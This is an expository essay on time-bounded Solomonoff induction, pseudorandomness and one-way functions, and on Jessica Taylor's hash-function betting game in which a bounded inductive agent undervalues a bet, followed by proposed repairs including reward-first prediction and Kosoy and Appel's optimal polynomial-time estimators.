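# Solomonoff induction with limited computing time, and observations it cannot predict in time

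## Solomonoff induction and what a time limit does to it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. It averages the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives short programs more weight than long ones. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) present it as a solution to the old problem of how to formalise the best possible inductive inference.

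No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it ranges over programs with no limit on their running time. The obvious remedy is to admit only programs that answer quickly, but past observations sometimes determine what comes next even though no fast program can work it out. For instance, the product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from it. A predictor restricted to fast programs has to treat such facts as if they were random. In this context, what past observations determine but no hypothesis within the time limit can extract is usually called hidden information. The probabilities that a predictor assigns to hidden information are sometimes as good as any fast method could supply. In other cases they are wrong as predictions or mislead an agent that acts on them.

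### The universal prior

Solomonoff induction treats observations as a string of bits and estimates, at each point, the probability that the next bit is 1. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that other inductive problems, such as classification, can also be put in this form.

Fix a universal machine U, that is, a computer that can run any program. Let it write its output one bit at a time without ever erasing. Now feed it fair coin flips in place of a program. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so

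M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x. "Minimal" means that the program would no longer print x if one cut bits off its end. A program ten bits longer than another contributes about a thousandth as much. To predict, one divides: the probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 added.

There is a second way to write the same thing, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses in a recent restatement. List the probability distributions over sequences that a program can at least approximate from below, call them μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and mix them:

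ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μᵢ(x), with w(i) = 2^(−K(i)).

Here K(i) is the length of the shortest program that describes the i-th distribution. The mixture ξ and the coin-flip prior M agree up to a constant factor. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that this is because any random process amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones, so a sum over deterministic programs already covers it.

Both forms depend on the choice of U, because different machines make different programs short. Many critics regard this dependence as the theory's main weakness.

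### Log loss and the dominance guarantee

Solomonoff induction weights its hypotheses by ordinary Bayesian updating. After each bit, it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis had assigned to the bit, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

Predictions can be scored by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the bit that occurred. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 0.15 bits for 0.9, and 3.32 bits for 0.1. Because probabilities multiply along a sequence, losses add, and the total loss of a hypothesis μ on a string x is −log₂ μ(x). If one hypothesis has a total loss five bits lower than another's, updating has raised its relative weight by a factor of 32.

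The central guarantee takes one line to prove. The mixture ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any single term: ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μᵢ(x). Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about losses:

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of hypothesis i + log₂(1/w(i)).

If a hypothesis has weight 2^(−L), the mixture loses at most L bits more than that hypothesis over the entire sequence, however long it runs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves this bound for any countable pool of predictors and every individual sequence, whatever its source. The bound therefore also applies to a pool of fast predictors, since that pool is countable.

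A different theorem, about convergence, assumes that some distribution μ in the pool generates the data. The mixture's predictions then converge to those of μ with probability 1. With the universal prior, the pool contains every computable distribution, so the theorem assumes only that μ is computable. Convergence is also quick. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, cite the result that if a predictor that knows μ makes E errors, the universal mixture makes at most on the order of √E more.

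### Why the ideal is uncomputable

One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) each time another one prints x. The running total never falls, and it approaches M(x). A prediction, however, is a ratio of two such totals, so it can move up and down as they grow. Leike and Hutter classify the predictions as "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right value. A later guess may still be worse than an earlier one, and one can never tell how close the current guess is.

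No program can compute the predictions of M, which Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction. Suppose some program could. Then a second program could use it to print a sequence z that always goes against the predictions. It would print 0 if M gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and print 1 otherwise. M gives each bit of z a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first t bits together at most 2^(−t). But z is the output of a computable process, which has some fixed weight w above zero in the mixture. By dominance, M gives the first t bits a probability of at least w for every t, which contradicts the upper bound once t is large enough that 2^(−t) is less than w.

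Hilary Putnam used this kind of argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal inductive logic. Sterkenburg states the general consequence, which is that a universal predictor cannot both eventually pick up every computable pattern and be computable itself.

### The bounded inductor

To get something a computer can run, let each hypothesis be a program that reads the n bits seen so far and returns, within c·n² steps for some fixed constant c, the probability that the next bit is 1. Computer scientists write this limit as O(n²). If the program overruns, count its answer as 1/2. Such a hypothesis is a next-bit predictor. The probability it gives to a whole history is the product of the probabilities it gave to the successive bits, and its starting weight is again 2^(−length). (The programming language must not allow one program to be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights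 from summing to more than 1.)

The number of programs needs a limit as well. A simple rule is to admit only programs of at most log₂ n bits at step n. There are fewer than 2n of these, and each enters with its original weight. A single prediction of the mixture then takes on the order of n³ steps. The resulting bounded inductor keeps the dominance property. From the step at which a next-bit predictor enters the mixture, the inductor's total loss exceeds the predictor's by at most the predictor's length in bits.

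A small example shows the machinery at work. Take three next-bit predictors:

- Coin, with weight 1/2, always gives a 1 the probability 0.5.
- Alternate, with weight 1/4, gives 0.5 for the first bit and afterwards puts 0.9 on a change from the previous bit.
- Ones, with weight 1/4, always gives a 1 the probability 0.8.

The observed bits are 0, 1, 0, 1.

| Bit observed | Probability the mixture gave it | Coin, weight after | Alternate, weight after | Ones, weight after |
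|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0 | 0.425 | 0.588 | 0.294 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 0.653 | 0.450 | 0.405 | 0.144 |
| 0 | 0.619 | 0.364 | 0.590 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.243 | 0.708 | 0.050 |

Over the four bits of data, the total loss is 4 bits for Coin, 1.46 for Alternate and 5.29 for Ones. The mixture loses 2.96 bits, which is 1.50 more than Alternate and within the guaranteed limit of 2 bits more, set by Alternate's starting weight of 1/4. The mixture gives a probability of 0.77 that the fifth bit is 0. This is lower than Alternate's 0.9 because Coin and Ones still have some weight.

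### One-way functions and pseudorandom bits

Hiding information requires a function that is easy to compute and hard to invert, which cryptographers call a one-way function. Call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. A function f is one-way if a fast algorithm computes it, but any fast algorithm given f(r), for a random string r of n bits, has only a negligible probability of finding an input that f maps to f(r). Negligible means that the probability eventually falls below 1/n, below 1/n², and below every further power as n grows. Multiplying two large primes is the classic candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so every result that relies on them is conditional. A proof that they exist would also settle the P versus NP question. Most computer scientists expect that they do exist, and much of modern cryptography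 depends on it.

A pseudorandom generator is a fast deterministic procedure G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. Every fast test for randomness must accept the output of G with the same probability as it accepts coin flips, up to a negligible difference. By a standard theorem of cryptography, pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

The output is far from random in the sense that a 256-bit seed allows at most 2^256 different outputs, out of 2^1,000,000 possible strings of a million bits. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed, find the one that matches the beginning of the output, and predict the rest.

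### Why the bounded inductor settles on 1/2

Suppose a time-limited inductor observes m bits from a pseudorandom generator with a random seed. Could any fast next-bit predictor achieve a total log loss noticeably lower than the m bits that result from assigning each bit probability 1/2?

On real coin flips, the chance that a predictor saves k bits or more is at most 2^(−k). The probabilities it assigns to all strings of length m sum to 1, so at most 2^(m−k) of the 2^m strings can receive a probability of 2^(−(m−k)) or more, which is what saving k bits requires. For k = 20, the chance is less than one in a million.

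We can turn the predictor into a test that runs it along the string, adds up its losses, and accepts if it saved at least 20 bits. If the predictor takes n² steps per bit, the test takes around m³ steps, which still counts as fast. A pseudorandom string must therefore pass the test about as rarely as coin flips do, so no fast predictor can save 20 bits on it with a probability noticeably above one in a million.

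By the same reasoning, the inductor's own probabilities must usually stay close to 1/2. Say the program that always returns 1/2 is ten bits long. Once that program has entered the pool, the inductor can lose at most ten bits more than the program does. Against coin flips, a prediction of 0.6 or 0.4 loses on average 0.029 bits more than a prediction of 1/2. The inductor can therefore be that far or farther from 1/2 only about 340 times on average, however long the sequence runs. Counting those departures is a fast test, so the count for pseudorandom bits must be practically the same.

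The bounded inductor needs a cap on program length because a program with the seed written into it would predict every bit correctly. If the seed has 256 bits, the program has at least about that many, and under the rule above it would enter the pool only around step 2^256. Without the cap, it would be in the pool from the start (provided G is quick enough to fit the time limit) with a tiny but positive weight, and dominance would hold the mixture's total loss to a few hundred bits. The mixture would in effect be searching through every seed. So the result depends on the inductor as a whole being fast, and a time limit on each hypothesis is not enough.

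On a million bits generated from a 256-bit seed, the unlimited mixture loses about 256 bits plus the length of a program for G, while the bounded inductor loses about a million bits. No fast predictor can do better on log loss, so the bounded inductor's probabilities of 1/2 are not a mistake. But probabilities can also be judged by the decisions they lead to. In *A problem with resource bounded Solomonoff induction and unpredictable environments* (2015), Jessica Taylor describes a betting game on a hash function in which a simple strategy outperforms an agent that relies on a bounded inductor.

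### What the convergence theorem no longer covers

Dominance still holds under a time limit, but the convergence theorem applies only if the pool contains the distribution that generates the data. A universal prior's pool includes every computable distribution, while a bounded inductor's includes only those whose next-bit probabilities a fast program can calculate. The forum post *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* points out that under a time limit, one has no reason to be sure that the true program is in the search space, which weakens the guarantee. The pseudorandom sequence is an example, since predicting it exactly requires a search through the seeds.

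Putnam's argument gives a worse example when applied to the bounded inductor. Let each new bit be the one to which the inductor assigns the lower probability. The inductor then never gives the actual bit a probability above one half. Yet the sequence follows a fixed rule, and a program that runs the inductor and picks the less likely bit predicts it without error. That program needs somewhat more time than the limit allows, so it is not among the programs the inductor uses.

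The predictions of two bounded inductors with different time limits can therefore differ forever. Let A be the inductor just described, and let B be one that admits programs taking up to n⁵ steps. Rerunning A over the whole history takes on the order of n⁴ steps, so the program that reverses A's predictions fits within B's limit. By dominance, B's total loss on the sequence is finite, so the probabilities it assigns to the actual bits approach 1, while A's stay at 1/2 or below.

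Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the objection that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary by pointing out that all versions of the universal prior converge on the same predictions, with probability 1, when the data come from a computable distribution. When critics object that the prior is uncomputable, they reply that one can use a computable approximation. Sterkenburg reports that these replies conflict, because different approximations need not converge with one another, so anyone who gives the second reply can no longer rely on the first. I find no way around this within the theory itself. One would have to argue for a particular machine and a particular time limit on other grounds.

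 Any such argument is an argument for a particular bias in what the predictor can learn.

Sterkenburg's own criticism goes further. He points out that for any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and finite bounds so that the method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore excludes no computable method. Any such approximation also loses the property that made the ideal attractive, its reliability on every computable pattern. This is a strong objection to calling a bounded inductor "universal". The dominance bound still holds, because it compares the inductor with a definite pool of fast predictors and doesn't depend on whether that pool approximates anything.

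Other recent criticism concerns Solomonoff induction even without a time limit. The convergence theorem holds with probability 1, which allows exceptions, including some sequences that look entirely typical. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) studies Martin-Löf random sequences, which pass every effective statistical test for having come from a given distribution. Earlier work had found such sequences, for fair coin flips, on which a universal predictor fails to converge. Saarinen extends this result to any computable distribution that keeps the probability of each bit a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. The proof builds the sequence bit by bit by comparing the predictor with the true distribution, and Saarinen concedes that such sequences look adversarial. The sequences on which the predictor fails have total probability zero, so in practice they matter much less than the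 failures caused by a time limit.

### Hypotheses that predict and hypotheses that generate

A pseudorandom sequence is easy to produce but hard to predict. This suggests a second kind of fast hypothesis, a generator, which uses random coin flips to produce a whole sequence quickly but doesn't have to give the probability of each next bit quickly.

Any fast next-bit predictor can be turned into a fast generator by repeatedly computing the probability that the next bit is 1, flipping a coin with that bias, and appending the result to the history. Turning a fast generator into a predictor is harder. To get the exact probability that the next bit is 1, one has to consider every sequence of coin flips that would have led the generator to print the history so far, and find the share of them that lead to a 1. With 256 coin flips, there are more than 10^77 possible sequences.

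The mixture of distributions and the machine fed with coin flips give the same prior up to a constant factor when there is no time limit, but under a time limit the choice between them determines which environments the pool contains. For example, a generator can flip n coins to get a string r, print f(r), and then print r, where f is a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same output. This takes almost no time. After it prints f(r), the only possible continuation is r. If a fast next-bit predictor gave r a probability of 1/100, drawing bits one after another from its predictions would produce r about once in a hundred attempts, so a few hundred attempts would usually invert f. Since f is one-way, no fast predictor can give r that much probability for more than a negligible share of the strings r.

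The kind of hypothesis used also affects how the theory handles randomness. Commenters on *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* discuss what happens when the data contain random bits. A deterministic program has to contain those bits, so it grows longer as they arrive. A program that computes a distribution can stay short, and so can a generator, which takes its random bits from the coin. But updating requires the probability that each hypothesis gave to the history, and for a generator that probability may be as slow to compute as the prediction itself. Adding generators to the pool would put the environment with f(r) and r back in it, but the inductor would be unable to work out in time how much weight the generator deserves.

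## A bet on a hash function that the bounded agent gets wrong

A generator can quickly print f(r) and then r, but no fast program can predict its output. Jessica Taylor's 2015 game places an agent in such an environment and lets it bet on whether the second string will match the first, which happens nine times in ten. A player who always bets on a match earns 0.9 per round on average, while an agent that plans with a bounded inductor ends up taking a safe 0.5. Taylor offered the game as a small model of a harder problem, in which an agent must rely on reasoning more powerful than its own.

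### The game

A hash function turns a string into another string that looks unrelated to it. The game needs only a one-way function, so let h be a one-way function that maps i-bit strings to i-bit strings for each length i. Round i goes as follows.

1. The environment draws a string s2 of i random bits. With probability 0.9 it sets s1 to h(s2), and otherwise it draws s1 at random as well.
2. The agent sees s1.
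3. The agent chooses action 0 or action 1.
4. The agent sees s2 and receives its reward. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays 1 if h(s2) equals s1, and 0 if it doesn't.

The action affects only the reward. At first the agent doesn't know how the environment draws the strings or sets the reward, and it has to learn both from experience. Since the strings grow by one bit per round, any fixed amount of searching eventually becomes insufficient.

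Action 1 pays 0.9 on average, plus a tiny amount for the rounds in which two unrelated strings happen to match. A player who cannot invert h has no way of telling from s1 whether the current round is one of the 90%. For such a player, always choosing action 1 is the best strategy. (Taylor's post describes this player as unable to tell anything about the reward "given s2", which must be a slip for s1, because s2 settles the reward. The post also has h_n in the reward rule where it needs h_i.)

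### The agent

The agent is a simplified variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose its actions. The agent's history is a single bit string that records s1, the action, s2 and the reward for every round so far. A bounded inductor predicts how this string continues.

To value an action, the agent considers every string that s2 might turn out to be. It multiplies the probability of that string by the reward it would then expect, and adds up the results:

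value(a) = Σ P(s2 | s1, a) × E(reward | s1, a, s2).

The sum runs over all 2^i strings of i bits. The agent usually takes the action with the higher value, but in round i it chooses at random with probability 1/(i+1). These random choices let it learn the rewards of actions it would otherwise avoid. Their expected number grows without limit but slowly, from about 7.5 over the first thousand rounds to about 14.4 over the first million, so exploration has almost no effect on the agent's average reward in the long run.

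### Round 20 in numbers

Taylor first argues that, after many rounds, a successful hypothesis must treat s1 as random bits and, once s2 has appeared, predict the reward correctly by computing h(s2) and comparing the result with s1. If a hypothesis lacks either feature, a short addition to its program supplies it, and the improved version's advantage over the original then grows without limit. The remaining task is to predict s2 from s1, and a hypothesis would have to invert the hash to do that well.

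Suppose for simplicity that no two strings have the same hash in round 20. Then exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible strings hashes to the displayed s1. A predictor that cannot find that string gives every string the same probability, 2^(−20). In the sum for action 1, the matching string contributes a reward of 1 and the others contribute 0, so the value is about 0.00000095. The agent therefore takes action 0, which has a value of 0.5. The true chance of a match is about 940,000 times the agent's estimate.

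A fast predictor can do slightly better than this. When the agent has to choose in round 20, its history is about 460 bits long (allowing two bits for each reward), so a limit of n² steps gives each prediction about 210,000 steps. If one hash takes 1,500 steps, a hypothesis can hash about 140 strings. It can therefore wait until 13 bits of s2 have appeared and then hash all 128 possible endings. If one of these gives s1, the hypothesis puts almost all its probability on that ending. This saves nearly seven bits of log loss in every matching round, so hypotheses that search this way will outweigh those that guess all 20 bits. But the search barely helps the agent choose its action, because it must choose before any of s2 has appeared, and the chance of guessing the first 13 bits correctly is 1 in 8,192.

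| Prediction of s2 in round 20 | Value of action 1 | Action the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time, inverts the hash | 0.9 | 1 |
| Fast, guesses all 20 bits | 0.00000095 | 0 |
| Fast, guesses 13 bits and searches for the last 7 | 0.00012 | 0 |

The agent soon lacks the time for a full search. By round 100 the history has about 10,300 bits, which allows some 70,000 hashes if a hash still takes 1,500 steps. That is enough to try every value of the last 16 bits. The agent has to guess the other 84, so the value of action 1 is around 5 × 10^(−26).

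The sum has 2^i terms, so computing it term by term would take too long. An agent with enough time to do that would find the matching string, so it could have inverted the hash. A fast agent would have to estimate the sum, for example by drawing a thousand strings from the inductor's predictions and averaging the rewards. In round 20, such a sample would almost never include the matching string, so the estimate would nearly always be 0.

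### Why no fast predictor escapes

No cleverer hypothesis within the time limit gives the matching strings more probability. This follows from the argument that showed f(r) and r to be unpredictable, once we account for the earlier rounds.

Suppose a next-bit predictor gave the strings that hash to s1 a total probability of 1% in round i, on average over the hashes that appear as s1. We could then use it to invert h on y, the hash of an unknown random string. We would first simulate the earlier rounds, which requires only coin flips, hashes and the choices of the agent, which is a fast program. Then we would enter y as s1, enter action 1, and draw s2 from the predictor bit by bit. This takes on the order of i⁵ steps, because the history length n grows like i² and each bit takes up to c·n² steps. The resulting s2 would hash to y 1% of the time, which is more than a one-way function allows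 once i is large.

Action 1 looks better than action 0 only if the predictor puts more than half its probability on matching strings. If the probability it puts on them averages ε over s1, this can happen for at most a fraction 2ε of the hashes. The agent therefore turns down the better bet in almost every round where s1 is a hash.

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) proves a more exact version for programs that write a string from left to right. It considers the pair f(x), x for a random x and a one-way function f. Suppose the program's expected log loss on the pair is d bits higher than the lowest achievable with unlimited time. Part of this excess falls on f(x) and the rest on x given f(x). Neither part can be negative, so the second is at most d. Let p be the probability that what the program writes after f(x)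 maps to f(x). The true x always does, so the program's excess loss in predicting whether the continuation maps to f(x) is log₂(1/p) bits. This cannot exceed its excess loss on x given f(x), so log₂(1/p) is at most d, and p is at least 2^(−d).

So a program within 10 bits of the ideal would invert f at least once in 1,024 attempts. Arnon and colleagues conclude that every fast program has an excess of more than log₂ n bits on n-bit strings when n is large enough. Their programs only have to draw the next symbol, not compute its probability, so the result covers every next-bit predictor.

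The agent's error depends largely on the requirement that a hypothesis predict one bit at a time. A program can quickly give the correct probability of a complete string s2 by computing one hash. It answers slightly over 0.9 if the string matches and 0.1 × 2^(−i) if it doesn't. But turning these answers into a probability for the first bit requires knowing whether the matching string begins with 0 or 1.

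If the inductor admitted hypotheses that assign probabilities to whole strings, it could not check that a program's probabilities add up to 1 over all 2^i strings, and a program that gave every string a probability of 1 would have no loss. Even if a hypothesis's probabilities did add up to 1, the agent would still have to find the matching string before the sum gave the right value.

### Why experience does not correct the error

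Whenever the agent tries action 1 in an exploratory round, it has a 90% chance of receiving a reward of 1. One might expect a few such rounds to teach it that action 1 is worth more than a millionth. To see why they don't, write out the loss of a hypothesis in a single round. Apart from the action, which the agent chooses itself, the loss has three parts:

loss on s1 + loss on s2 given s1 + loss on the reward given s1, the action and s2.

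The value of action 1 is not among them. It is the expected reward given s1 and the action, before s2 is known, and the inductor never has to predict the reward at that point. By the time it predicts the reward, s2 is already part of the history. A good hypothesis can then hash s2, find that it matches and predict a reward of 1, so it loses almost nothing on the reward. It did lose bits on s2 itself (20 bits in round 20, if it guessed the whole string), but every other fast hypothesis lost most of those bits too, so none of them gains much weight when s2 matches.

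Scoring the value directly would reveal the error immediately. A hypothesis that gave a reward of 1 the probability 2^(−20) before seeing s2 would lose 20 bits each time a match occurred, or 18 bits per round on average. One that gave it probability 0.9 would lose 0.47 bits per round on average. Repairs to the agent start from this difference.

More experience can even make the agent worse. For example, two hypotheses might both treat the strings as coin flips and differ only in how they predict the reward for action 1.

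- Rate ignores the strings and always gives a reward of 1 the probability 0.9.
- Check hashes s2 and predicts a reward of 1 if the result equals s1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that the program for Check is 100 bits longer than the one for Rate and that both are in the pool from the beginning. At first nearly all the weight is on Rate, which predicts an average reward of 0.9 for action 1. The agent takes action 1 and does as well as any fast player can. But in each such round Rate's log loss is 0.47 bits on average and Check's is almost zero, so after about 210 rounds the accumulated difference offsets Check's extra 100 bits. When Rate's share of the weight drops below 0.56, the value of action 1 falls below 0.5 and the agent switches to action 0. From then on it receives a reward of 0.5 in all but its exploratory rounds. Its reward has dropped by almost half, even though its predictions of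 the reward have become more accurate.

Exploring more often would not help, because even if the agent took action 1 in every round, Check would keep gaining weight relative to Rate. But the switch can come very late. Under the log₂ n cap on program length, Check enters the pool only after more than 2^100 bits of history, and until then the agent may well keep betting correctly.

A pseudorandom sequence poses no such problem, because no fast test can distinguish the inductor's probabilities from the truth. Taylor's game has an easy test: hash s2 and see whether it matches. The inductor's predictions for round 20 imply that a match will almost never happen, yet it happens nine times in ten. By a standard theorem, any fast test that distinguishes a string from coin flips also gives a fast way to predict some of its bits slightly better than chance. Here those are the last few bits of s2, whose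 possible values a fast hypothesis can search. But the theorem guarantees only a slight advantage, which is too small to correct the value of action 1.

A general result guarantees that good predictions lead to good estimates of reward. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) traces it to papers from 2011 and 2016. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected rewards under two models differ by no more than the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. This largest difference in probability is at most √(0.35 × L), where L is the excess log loss in bits.

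In round 20, a predictor that guesses all of s2 has an average excess of 17.5 bits over one with unlimited time. The guarantee then bounds the error in the value of action 1 by 2.5, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. The values of the two actions differ by 0.4, and ensuring a smaller error than that would require an excess under 0.46 bits. No fast predictor has an excess nearly that small, so the guarantee, though true, does not help.

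### What the hash function has to satisfy

Taylor assumes that inverting the hash takes on the order of 2^i steps. This is not enough if it describes only the worst case, because a function could be that hard to invert on a few strings and easy on the rest. The inductor would then learn to invert it in most rounds. If half the strings were easy, the agent would take action 1 on those and action 0 on the others, for an average of about 0.7.

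The argument needs a one-way function, which is hard to invert on nearly all random inputs. Cryptographers can construct one from a function that is hard to invert on only a modest share of its inputs. They apply the function to many independent strings and join the results, so that an attacker has to invert every piece. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) uses this construction, which is due to Andrew Yao.

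In another respect, Taylor's assumption is stronger than it has to be. Inverting the hash doesn't need to take exponential time, as long as every fast algorithm nearly always fails.

If one-way functions did not exist at all, the game would lose its force. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved this in effect in 1990, in a theorem that *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) restates. Take any fast program that turns coin flips into an output. Given only the output, can a fast algorithm draw a set of coin flips that might have produced it, with nearly the right probabilities? According to the theorem, such an algorithm exists for every program if and only if one-way functions do not. (The restated version promises success only for infinitely many input lengths, and allows the algorithm some extra information for each length.)

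In the game, the coin flips used to generate s1 include s2. If one-way functions did not exist, the agent could therefore draw candidates for s2 that matched s1 about 90% of the time, at least in infinitely many rounds. Averaging the reward over these candidates would give action 1 a value of about 0.9.

The hash need not hide every bit of its input, since a one-way function may copy the first half of the string into its output and scramble only the second half. A fast predictor could then read ten of the 20 bits of s2 directly from the hash in round 20. If it did no searching, the value of action 1 would be 1/1,024, and the agent would still choose action 0.

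Under the stronger assumption that one-way functions exist, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that there are sequences that a fast program can generate, compress perfectly and decompress, but on which every fast next-symbol predictor has an excess loss of nearly n bits. Arnon and colleagues describe each sequence as the output of a pseudorandom generator followed by its seed. This is close to a matching round of the game, with the seed in the role of s2.

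Another common assumption is that hashes look like random strings. This affects which fast strategy is best, but the agent fails either way. Suppose every hash began with a 0. Any s1 that began with a 1 would then have to be one of the random strings, and a careful player would take the safe 0.5 in those rounds. They make up 5% of the total, so the player's average would rise from 0.9 to 0.925, while the bounded agent would still earn 0.5.

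When no two strings have the same hash, as in the example for round 20, the hash of a random string is exactly random, so even a player with unlimited time cannot tell the matching rounds from the others by looking at s1. If the hash function instead behaves like a random function, about 37% of all strings are not the hash of any string. A player with unlimited time could recognise them and would earn about 0.918. If no fast test can tell hashes from random strings, a fast player gains nothing from this.

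### From single hypotheses to the mixture

Taylor argues about individual hypotheses, but the agent uses a mixture of them. Even if each hypothesis gives matching strings almost no probability, their average might not, because its weights change after s1 appears. In principle, updating could shift the weight in each round to whichever hypotheses happen to be right about that particular s1.

This cannot happen if program length is capped, because the whole inductor is then a fast next-bit predictor. So the argument about drawing s2 bit by bit applies directly to the mixture, however its weights change.

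Without a cap, it does happen. For each 100-bit string g, consider the program that behaves like Check except in round 100, where it predicts h(g) for s1 and then g for s2. It needs about 100 more bits than Check to store g and perhaps 30 for the instruction, so it starts with 2^(−130) times Check's weight. When s1 appears, only the program with the matching g survives. It gave s1 a probability of 1, while Check gave it 2^(−100), so the program's weight relative to Check rises to 2^(−30). That is small, but much larger than the probability of 2^(−100) that Check gives to the right s2. If the match then occurs, the program's relative weight rises by another factor of 2^100, to 2^70.

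Writing down s2 adds 100 bits to a program and saves 200, because s2 also determines s1. A program that contains the strings for a long run of rounds needs its instructions only once. Over time, such programs dominate the uncapped mixture, which includes versions for every possible continuation. Each new s1 eliminates the versions with the wrong entry for that round, and the mixture eventually gives the right s2 a probability of about 0.9. An agent that used this mixture would take action 1.

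Like the uncapped mixture that searches through every seed, this one is too slow to use. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) reports the general result that, roughly, one can compute the probabilities of a time-bounded universal mixture efficiently if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Similarly, according to *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, one-way functions exist if and only if it is at least mildly hard, for random strings, to compute the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit.

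Taylor's post limits the running time of each hypothesis but not its length. The inductor, as literally described, would therefore learn to bet correctly, although nobody could run it in time.

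## Predicting the reward without predicting the observation

In the hash betting game, the bounded agent values action 1 by going through every possible value of s2, and almost none of them match. Taylor's own remedy is to make the agent ignore s2, so that its history contains only s1, the action and the reward for each round. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 nine times in ten, and no fast hypothesis can predict the exceptions from s1, so the inductor comes to give that reward a probability of 0.9. The hypothesis Check, which eventually misled the agent by hashing s2, can no longer do so because s2 is not in the history.

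A commenter on Taylor's post suggested keeping s2 but predicting the reward first. The history of a round then reads s1, action, reward, s2, and the inductor's probability for the last two items is

P(reward, s2 | s1, a) = P(reward | s1, a) × P(s2 | s1, a, reward).

The choice of action depends only on the first factor, which is 0.9 for a reward of 1. The inductor still cannot find the matching string afterwards, but by then the agent has already chosen. The total log loss rises by 0.47 bits in each round with action 1, because the inductor can no longer read the reward off s2. The commenter suggested as a general rule that rougher predictions should come later, but admitted that this is not obviously the abstract reasoning Taylor was looking for.

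Old values of s2 can be worth keeping. Suppose the environment draws s1 at random whenever the previous round's s2 began with 000, and otherwise sets s1 to the hash of s2. An agent that ignores s2 takes action 1 every time and earns 0.875 per round. An agent that keeps the old strings can take the safe 0.5 after a string that begins with 000, and earn 0.9375 per round (as long as the hash doesn't reveal the first three bits).

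Another commenter proposed having the inductor predict the reward directly from the present observation and action, without first predicting the observations in between. This direct reward estimate is also 0.9 in Taylor's game. Someone in the thread replied that this seems to solve the problem but might not work in games where the action affects more than the reward.

All these repairs work only if the agent tries action 1 often enough. Suppose a hypothesis that gives action 1 a 40% chance of reward is 20 bits shorter than one that gives it 90%. The agent then starts by choosing action 0 and tries action 1 only when exploring. If the 90% hypothesis is correct, each try shifts the evidence toward it by 0.79 bits on average, so the value of action 1 exceeds 0.5 after about 23 tries. If half of the exploratory choices are action 1, that many tries take more than 10^19 rounds with Taylor's exploration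 rate of 1/(i+1). They take under 600 rounds with a rate of 1/√i, and exploration still becomes negligible in the long run.

### Optimal estimators

Vanessa Kosoy defined direct estimates precisely. She introduced "optimal predictor schemes" in a series of forum posts in 2015 and later developed them into a longer theory with Alexander Appel. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, announced the theory in *New paper* (2016) as a framework for reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that one could in principle calculate.

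*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) begins with a bet on a car's number plate. A friend claims that 7614829 is composite and offers you odds of 10 to 1. You can't factor the number in your head, but you know that about 6% of numbers of this size are prime. You can also see that it is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the chance that it is prime to about 22%. At those odds you should take the bet. The number is in fact 271 × 28,099, so in classical probability theory the chance that it is prime is 0.

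Kosoy and Appel treat the 22% as an approximate answer, and they judge approximate answers by how well a method does over many questions. An estimation problem consists of a probability distribution over questions for each size k, and a function f that gives the true numerical answer f(x) to each question x. A fast estimator P is optimal if, for every other fast estimator Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

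where ε(k) becomes small as k grows. How quickly it must shrink depends on the version of the definition. In the strictest version, ε(k) is negligible in the cryptographic sense.

For Taylor's game, the question is the history up to s1 together with action 1, and the answer is the expected reward. If no two strings have the same hash, the answer is 0.9 plus a tiny amount for accidental matches, whatever s1 is. The estimator never has to predict s2, because s2 is not part of the question.

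The definition also gives the right result for a hard-core bit, which is a bit of a random string r that no fast algorithm can guess from h(r) noticeably better than tossing a coin. Kosoy and Appel prove that the constant estimate 1/2 is optimal for such a bit if h is a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same output.

### Finding an estimator by trial

Kosoy's post *bounded solomonoff induction using optimal predictor schemes* describes a procedure that finds an optimal estimator by testing programs. With a computing budget of j, the procedure works as follows.

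1. Take the first j programs, starting with the shortest.
2. For each program, draw j² test questions with answers. Run the program for j steps on each question, and average the squared differences between its outputs and the answers.
3. Run the program with the lowest average error on the real question for j steps, and return its output.

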